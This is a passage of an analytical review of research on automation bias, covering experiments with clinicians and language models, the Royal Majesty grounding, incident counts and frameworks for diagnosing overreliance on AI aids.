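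The 35 included papers had 19,774 participants in total, but 9,000 came from a single survey experiment about identifying aircraft. The median paper had 124 participants, and the smallest had nine radiologists.

Romeo and Conti synthesise the findings in words and do not pool effects. The tasks included reading X-rays, choosing job candidates and solving mazes, and the studies measured reliance in different ways, so an average would have been hard to interpret. Without pooled effects, their review can't show how large the effect of any factor is.

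They agree with Goddard on most points. Trust and task complexity remain the main influences, high workload and time pressure add to the risk, and professional experience gives some protection. They also agree with Lyell and Coiera that verification complexity is important.

However, three of the papers found no automation bias. Their participants mainly followed advice that fitted what they already believed. In one, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more inclined to act on a low score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan rather than Dutch. People who respond this way may defer to an algorithm in one case and resist it in the next, so a study that uses only one kind of advice could easily give a wrong estimate of how prone they are to overreliance.

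### Confidence and the disposition to trust

Romeo and Conti doubt that confidence alone protects people from over-relying on automation. Their best evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Bond and colleagues had 30 physicians read heart tracings. Wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists) and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Confidence predicted accuracy only among the fellows.

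The review also cites a study of 220 psychiatrists whose confidence was about the same whether the AI's recommendation was right or wrong. This is weaker evidence than the review suggests. It shows that bad advice did not lower the psychiatrists' confidence, but not whether the more confident ones were better at resisting it. Two other medical studies in the review found that confidence was associated with accuracy. Confidence probably helps when it reflects skill, but researchers can't tell whether it does by measuring confidence alone.

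According to Romeo and Conti, the earlier view was that a general predisposition to trust is the strongest driver of automation bias. They cite contrary evidence from Klingbeil and colleagues, who had 319 people play a financial cooperation game with advice. People who trusted the advice in that situation followed it more, while people with a more trusting disposition followed it less. In a study of 223 dermatologists, however, a trusting disposition contributed to overreliance indirectly, by raising trust in the specific system.

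The two reviews may disagree less than this implies. Goddard's thesis emphasizes trust that doesn't match a system's reliability, and the experiment with general practitioners also found that trust in the particular system mattered while general trust did not. Most of this evidence suggests that researchers should ask people how much they trust the system they are using, instead of how trusting they are in general.

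### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer and the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers also randomised whether the recommendation was correct. They measured reliance as the share of answers that participants changed in the rounds with a recommendation.

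Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They scored each participant's background in AI from a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching after advice from an AI. The chance peaked at 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% at the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least background are averse to AI, people in the middle over-rely on it, and those with the most background rely on it about the right amount.

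The fall at the top is less certain than these figures suggest. With the other factors held constant, the model's curve is:

change in log-odds of switching = 1.289 × score − 1.547 × score²

This is highest at a score of about 0.42 and returns to zero at about 0.83. The 16% corresponds to a score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86, so those with the most background were about as likely to switch as those with none. The position of the peak is also unclear, because the unadjusted switching rates peaked near the average score of 0.23.

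The score also doesn't measure knowledge very directly. The quiz counted for a fifth of the score, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 people got both questions fully right, so "moderate knowledge" in this study mostly means having heard of AI and used some of it.

A more basic problem is that this measure, like any switch fraction, counts helpful and harmful switches together. Horowitz and Kahn do report that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowing about AI helps, but it leaves out people who wrongly ignored good advice.

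People who did well in practice also switched less. Those who got all five practice rounds right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn treat practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, but the scores measure skill at least as much.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a real command post. No aircraft was at risk, and participants had little to check the advice against. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to resist advice, and many of the wrong switches might not meet Jovchevski and colleagues' condition that contradicting evidence was available.

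Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect those personnel to perform differently. Later evidence counts against this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less susceptible to automation bias. Training may explain the difference, but so may the academy's selection of students, and comparing two existing groups can't separate these explanations.

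### What workers report about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with generative AI. They all used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least weekly, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

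The survey covers real work, including tasks that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and workers can explain when and why they check. But it can't show whether they accepted any wrong output. A worker who uses AI to reformat a table may trust it completely, hardly think about the result, and be right to do so. The survey would also miss people like the students in Manzey's life-support simulation who opened every reading but didn't notice the contradiction, because they would probably report having checked carefully.

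The direction of cause is unclear too. Confidence may lead workers to check more, but checking often may also make them more confident as they find and fix mistakes. Because everyone in the survey used AI weekly, it provides little evidence about people who distrust the tools enough to avoid them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, covers overreliance under risks to human autonomy. It classes these as systemic risks, separate from malfunctions such as unreliable output. The report describes evidence on AI risks in general as slow to emerge and difficult to assess, and this is true of the evidence on who over-relies.

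### Which personal factors hold up

Of the factors linked to less over-reliance, domain expertise has the strongest evidence. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those who diagnosed more accurately at the start and those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI recommendations. This is only a correlation, but in a small experiment on loan decisions, giving non-experts relevant knowledge also made them rely less on wrong predictions. Expertise doesn't fully protect people, however. In the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

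Trust in a particular system predicts reliance fairly consistently, but people who trust a system tend to accept more of both its good and bad advice. A trusting disposition predicts reliance much less consistently, and so does confidence unless it comes with skill.

AI literacy plausibly helps people rely on AI appropriately, but the evidence is limited. Romeo and Conti say it does, based mainly on Horowitz and Kahn's results. They also cite an experiment in which people checked more after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but a specific warning like that is different from a general understanding of AI.

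The evidence on need for cognition, meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, comes from one experiment with 199 people. Those with a high need for cognition benefited more from cognitive forcing functions. Romeo and Conti take this to mean that the trait reduces susceptibility to automation bias, but it may only mean that people with the trait respond better to being made to think.

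## Experiments with professionals and with language models

Expertise protects people from wrong advice only up to a point, and an experiment with radiologists gives some idea of the limit. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

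| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were correct 45.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. This figure is rough because there were only five very experienced readers.

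RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes these results as a fall in accuracy. But the experiment had no readings without suggestions, so it can't show whether radiologists read mammograms less accurately with the AI than without it. If the inexperienced readers would have been right 55% of the time alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 35. If they would have been right only 30% of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by just 10 points, and right ones account for the other 50 points of the 60-point gap.

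*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that the readings had no real consequences. At that error rate, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy works out at 62%. With an aid that was wrong 5% of the time, it would be 77%, provided they responded to right and wrong suggestions as before.

### Radiologists with working software

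Kim, Schramm and colleagues' *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) narrows two of these gaps by using a commercial program and also measuring what readers did without it. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

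The three least experienced readers were certain that these harmless spots were not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots with the software, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way, and the middle group's drop from 18 to 14 was not significant.

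The software also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A missed aneurysm can burst and kill the patient, so some unnecessary scans may be justified. All three groups read faster with the software, by about 43 seconds a scan on average.

The very experienced readers resisted wrong advice much better here than in the mammography experiment. This could be chance, since one group had three readers and the other had five. The difference in tasks could also explain it, because a mark on a scan directs the reader to one spot she can inspect, while a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image.

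Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A follow-up scan is therefore poor evidence that the AI has convinced anyone. Kim and colleagues also collected separate ratings of suspicion, which are better evidence, and these rose among inexperienced readers as well.

False marks test only commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study that measured omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed the cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Alberdi and colleagues had found a similar fall with much older software, but they compared two separate groups of readers rather than the same readers with and without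 prompts. The newer study was small, and its test set had an unusually large number of AI errors.

### Pathologists and the countdown

Rosbach and colleagues also used a working AI with its actual errors. About half of its results were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors. The 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with the AI. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI helped overall, as the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

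The 7% automation bias rate in this experiment comes from a different measure. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the truth. If the true figure is 20% and the AI suggests 30%, a pathologist who moves from 24% to 26% has made an automation bias error. Following the AI from 30% to 80% when the true figure is 35% doesn't count as an error, although the second estimate is far worse than the first. The 7% is also a share of all the aided estimates, so it can't be compared with the error rates for wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment.

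The AI's influence looks less favourable by the 25% standard. The experts switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29 times, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times. An aid can bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still move more of them to the wrong side of a threshold that matters for treatment than to the right side.

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, with 19 in each condition. It did seem to make them worse, as the final estimates in these cases were 27.8 points from the truth under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. The estimates varied so much that a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance roughly one time in five, even if we treat every case as independent.

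There is firmer evidence that the countdown increased reliance in general. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, a significant difference. But a countdown does not closely reproduce the conditions of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting and a pathologist can choose to spend longer on a difficult one.

### Physicians with a language model

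A language model can give a doctor a whole diagnosis with reasons, which takes more work to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half were given unaltered recommendations, while the rest were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

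Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If all the harm came from the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among physicians who consulted ChatGPT, since its errors couldn't mislead physicians who didn't read them.

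The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference between the groups may come from good advice that the second group didn't get. The course clearly did not make the physicians immune to automation bias. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course, because all of them had taken it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI recommendations reportedly lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold.

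Some of this effect may have little to do with machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A study that only compares right and wrong AI advice can't separate deference to automation from an ordinary willingness to take advice.

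Physicians can also get too little out of a good model. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that the same review covers, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which. If a hospital responded to the Pakistani trial by telling its doctors to be more sceptical, they could end up getting even less out of a good model.

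Most of the randomised evidence on language models and doctors comes from written cases like these, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A written case gives every doctor the same facts. In a live consultation, the model's suggestion may appear while the doctor is still asking questions, so a wrong one could also affect what she finds out.

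### Giving up "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require people to answer, though sometimes the best response is to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 members of the public, who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that a language model trained mostly on online text would tend to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

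In the first experiment, people could ask the live model each question. Later experiments used answers the model had given earlier, and the last one showed them automatically. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
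|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest, but correct answers fell throughout. Across the conditions where Marcoccia and colleagues scored accuracy and no money was at stake, they fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, the average rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

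Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know it was. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably expect it to be right about a uniform, and with no money at stake, a wrong answer carried no penalty. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of overreliance. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

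People were more careful when money was at stake. In the second experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and in the third on 4.53 instead of 5.27. Among people with the AI, correct answers rose by five to seven percentage points in all three experiments that used money. These people also declined to answer somewhat more often in the third and fourth experiments, but not significantly more often in the second. The researchers had predicted that money would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but none of the three experiments confirmed this.

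Most of the problem remained even with the incentive. With these payments, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents. Larger sums might have made them more careful, but the experiments didn't test any.

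The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With one of those models, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might have scored better than people without AI. The experiments show that people will accept a model's answers on subjects it handles badly, but not how often people meet such subjects or whether they would say "I don't know" just as rarely if the model were usually right.

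### Selective adherence and weaker effects

Some experiments, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 research on Dutch teachers' contracts, have found no general tendency to follow the machine. People in that study followed a low score more readily if it fitted an ethnic stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) argues that selective adherence is especially dangerous when the algorithm is also biased, because the person who should correct the algorithm may share its prejudice.

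Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach ran a related online experiment on hiring, in which 260 people chose candidates for two jobs using editable scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. For some participants, the scores were biased against one group of applicants. About 60% of these participants did not report noticing the bias when asked directly, yet they changed more scores than people with the unbiased algorithm did. They apparently noticed that particular scores were wrong without seeing what the errors had in common.

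That is encouraging for applicants whose scores someone corrects, but less so for the employer, who may never learn that the algorithm needs fixing. Participants with more negative attitudes toward the applicants were more likely to miss the bias. More edits also don't prove that people removed all of the unfairness.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that much of the disagreement between studies comes from who takes part. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Of the studies that found it, five used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. Three gave experts a realistic version of their own task and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias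 gave experts tasks that suited their jobs.

The pattern is plausible, but the count is rough, since five, two and three add up to ten studies, not nine. Weak evidence of an effect also doesn't mean the effect is weak. Crowd workers differ from experts in knowledge and motivation, so comparing them can't show which matters. The mammography experiment doesn't fit the pattern well, because its radiologists were doing something close to their own job and wrong suggestions still misled them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) points to the type of task and the level of automation as signs of whether people will follow an algorithm too much or too little, and either could differ between two studies that both use experts.

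### When errors are more common than in use

The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, and it made at least one false mark on half of the brain scans. For physicians in the group with flawed advice, the advice contained errors in half of the cases, and the model could correctly answer almost none of the film questions. Researchers have a practical reason for using such high error rates. If the mammography aid had been wrong 2% of the time, each radiologist would have had to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

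Experiments like these, especially those that include a comparison with unaided work, can show that wrong advice changes professionals' answers. Researchers can't use them to predict how many patients an aid will harm, because the number of errors and people's alertness to them may differ in normal use.

Trials in routine care measure the overall result of AI support directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Screening with AI support also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms in the completed trial. The programme found more than enough additional cancers to make up for any that readers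 missed because the AI had missed them. But the trial didn't count those missed cancers separately, so automation bias may still have reduced the benefit.

*Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

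## Accidents, incident records and frameworks for diagnosing deployments

Accident reports cover events that experiments can't, because researchers can't let an aid's mistake put a ship aground or wait three years for a single failure. Investigators can also trace causes that don't arise in a laboratory, such as a company's decision not to buy training. But they don't investigate voyages on which a crew behaved the same way and arrived safely.

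### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston, with 1,509 people aboard. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives a detailed account of the voyage.

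About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method does not account for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then showed the letters DR and SOL in small type. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm.

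The receiver marked its estimates as invalid, but the autopilot came from another manufacturer, and its designers had not programmed it to read that marker. It therefore steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions. Wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour. After about 34 hours (Lee and See's figure of 24 is too low), the ship was 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

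The ship had several safeguards that could have revealed the error:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Hourly positions plotted on a paper chart | The officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver |
| Autopilot's position alarm | It compared two estimates that used the same compass and speed data |
| Depth alarm | It was still on the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |
| Spotting the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes | A radar target appeared at the expected time and place, but it was probably a different buoy |
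| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It worked, but the officers did not compare it properly with the GPS |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C twice that evening and found a difference of about a mile. By then the ship must have been well over ten miles off course, and the NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking.

The second officer, who took the next watch, never saw the second buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes don't normally see, and then blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged both reports and did nothing. If he had switched the radar from its 6-mile range to 12 miles, he would have seen Nantucket.

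In Skitka's flight simulation, students could check the aid against gauges that were always accurate. But on the *Royal Majesty*, the chart and the position alarm depended on the same faulty information as the autopilot. Plotting the ship's position more often would not have helped unless the officers had taken positions from another source.

The NTSB named four causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them adequately, faults in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The autopilot's manufacturer had offered classroom and simulator training, but the ship's owner had bought none. The investigators suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS might have persuaded the officers they didn't need a second source. They recommended formal training, automatic comparison of independent position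 receivers, and alarms that continue until someone silences them.

### Hindsight and the word "complacency"

*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) goes through the same events from the crew's point of view, which helps explain why they missed what is obvious in hindsight. The letters DR and SOL were on the display throughout, but they were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain. Officers went there to plot the ship's position, so they looked for the position figures and found them. The one-second chirp sounded during a busy departure and could easily have gone unheard.

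Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish between information that investigators can later show was available and information that people could realistically have noticed at the time. They criticize the NTSB for citing research on why people are poor monitors of automation, then explaining the accident by the officers' shortcomings. This is somewhat unfair, since the NTSB also blamed the training and the design. Their approach also explains the missed letters better than it explains the second officer's false report about the buoy. His trust in the GPS may explain why he wasn't worried, but not why he told the captain he had seen the buoy.

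Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a broader criticism, with complacency as their main example. They argue that complacency replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. The reasoning can also become circular, as it does if investigators say the officers missed the letters because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the letters.

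Experimenters can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring participants' checking separately from its result, as Manzey's group did in the life-support simulation. Experiments can also produce evidence against the theory, as these did against learned carelessness.

This is a good defense of the experiments, but it doesn't help much with accidents. Nobody recorded where the ship's officers looked, so calling them complacent is still an inference from what went wrong. The two sides are also closer than they seem, because Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to study characteristics of performance instead of uncertain states of mind, and a log of which readings people open comes close to that.

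### Counting reported incidents

A single accident can't show how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues counted cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI. They used three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to classify whether each of 1,339 incidents involved overreliance, based on its title and description. All three models classified 147 incidents, or 11%, as involving overreliance.

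One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models' joint label on 78. The researcher and the models each labelled 37 incidents as overreliance, but only 26 incidents were in both sets. According to the published description of this check, half of the sample came from incidents the models had labelled as overreliance. That would be 50 incidents, which is inconsistent with the 37 reported.

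If the 37 is right and the same error rates held across the whole database, the researcher would have accepted about 103 of the models' 147 cases and added about 208 that they missed:

- cases the researcher would accept: 147 × 26/37 ≈ 103
- cases the models missed: 1,192 × 11/63 ≈ 208

That makes 311 incidents (23% of the database), about twice the models' count. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger quantitative claims.

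Even with perfect labels, a rate of overreliance couldn't be calculated from the database, because it doesn't record how often people used these systems without an incident. Suppose one product has 10 reported incidents in a million uses and another has 20 in ten million. The second has twice as many reports but a fifth as many per use. Reports can also increase because more people use AI or because journalists take more interest in it.

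Many errors never reach the database. People seldom report a wrong answer that did no harm, and they can't report one that nobody noticed. This is a particular problem for studying automation bias, because people who don't check an answer are unlikely to find out it was wrong.

### User, design and organisation

The 2024 study from CSET illustrates its three levels of causes (user, technical design and organisation) with real accidents.

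The example for users is Tesla's Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In its first fatal US crash, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, the regulator began investigating the update.

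CSET says the cause is a gap between what drivers think the system can do and what it can do. It proposes setting qualification standards for users and making sure developers explain their systems clearly. But one of CSET's own examples suggests that understanding is not enough. In the weeks before the 2016 crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and admitted to missing exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that this was not a recommended use, so he evidently knew he shouldn't do it. The regulator also concluded that Autopilot's design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged, which makes the case an example of poor design as much as of user error.

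On technical design, CSET compares Airbus and Boeing. Airbus's automation stops pilots from taking the aircraft beyond certain limits, while Boeing's warns them but lets them override it. Both approaches have a good safety record, and CSET finds that problems arise when a manufacturer departs from its approach or fails to explain a change. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls, but did not explain it properly to pilots. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, put more emphasis on training, blaming the insistence that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. They also say that pilots and airlines didn't know the software existed.

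The Airbus case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. They failed to recognise the stall despite a warning, partly because so many other alerts were going off. CSET also reports the concern that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on automation, much as Bainbridge had feared.

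Neither case is a clear example of automation bias. The 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the software, so they couldn't have trusted it too much, and the Air France crew failed to act on a correct warning. CSET recommends keeping designs consistent and explaining any departures. That would have helped the 737 MAX pilots, but the Air France crew needed clearer alerts and more practice at flying by hand.

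The organisational example compares two similar American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot twice misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the wrong target, so a legal requirement for human approval would not have prevented them.

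The Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement, and in 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error. According to CSET, the ship's AEGIS system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, already fighting Iranian ships, reported it as a descending military one and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. CSET recommends that organisations regularly check that their policies suit both the technology and their goals.

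The comparison suggests that an organisation's policy can influence which kind of error its staff make, but it can't show which policy is safer, because it covers only a few accidents, which happened 15 years apart in different wars. The criticism of rote drills fits Hollnagel and Dekker's argument that procedures cover only the situations their writers imagined, so safety also depends on people's ability to adapt.

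CSET also describes a case in which more sceptical users would not have been enough. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The organisation accepted the computer's figures despite substantial evidence against them.

### Three diagnoses of one hospital

Ibrahim and colleagues also sort causes into three groups, but they separate the model from the system around it and have no group for the organisation. Model factors include human-like language, flattery and unwarranted certainty. System factors include the interface and explanations, and user factors include experience and limited attention.

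*Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) uses bowtie analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst draws the unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right are meant to limit the harm if it happens.

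A hypothetical case shows how the approaches differ. A language model drafts discharge summaries for a hospital's emergency department. One night the link to the laboratory fails, and the model writes "blood tests normal" based on the previous day's results. The doctor could check the laboratory's own system, but that requires a separate login. Six patients are waiting, and the hospital expects her to finish each discharge in ten minutes. She signs the summary, and the patient goes home with a dangerously high potassium level.

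The three approaches might lead to these diagnoses and remedies:

| Approach | Diagnosis | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | The doctor didn't know the program could use old results; the screen didn't show their date; the ten-minute target discouraged checking | Test staff on the program's limits; show the date; review the target |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The model sounded certain; nothing in the interface slowed the doctor down; she had too little attention to spare | Train the model to express uncertainty; add a step before signing; teach staff how models fail |
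| Bowtie analysis | No barrier stopped the old results from reaching the summary, and none protected the patient after the doctor signed it | Block summaries when the link is down; have the laboratory phone a doctor about dangerous results |

The ten-minute target fits easily into CSET's organisational level, but CSET treats workload and time pressure as a separate set of factors outside the scope of its study. The attention model, by contrast, gives competing tasks a central role. Ibrahim and colleagues recognise that people with too much to process may skip checking, but their main remedy for users is education, which wouldn't give this doctor any more time.

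Training the model to express uncertainty may not help here either. If the model's input contains no sign that the link has failed, the model has no basis for marking the results as uncertain. Blocking the summary would deal with the fault directly, just as a loud alarm might have alerted the *Royal Majesty*'s crew to the broken cable.

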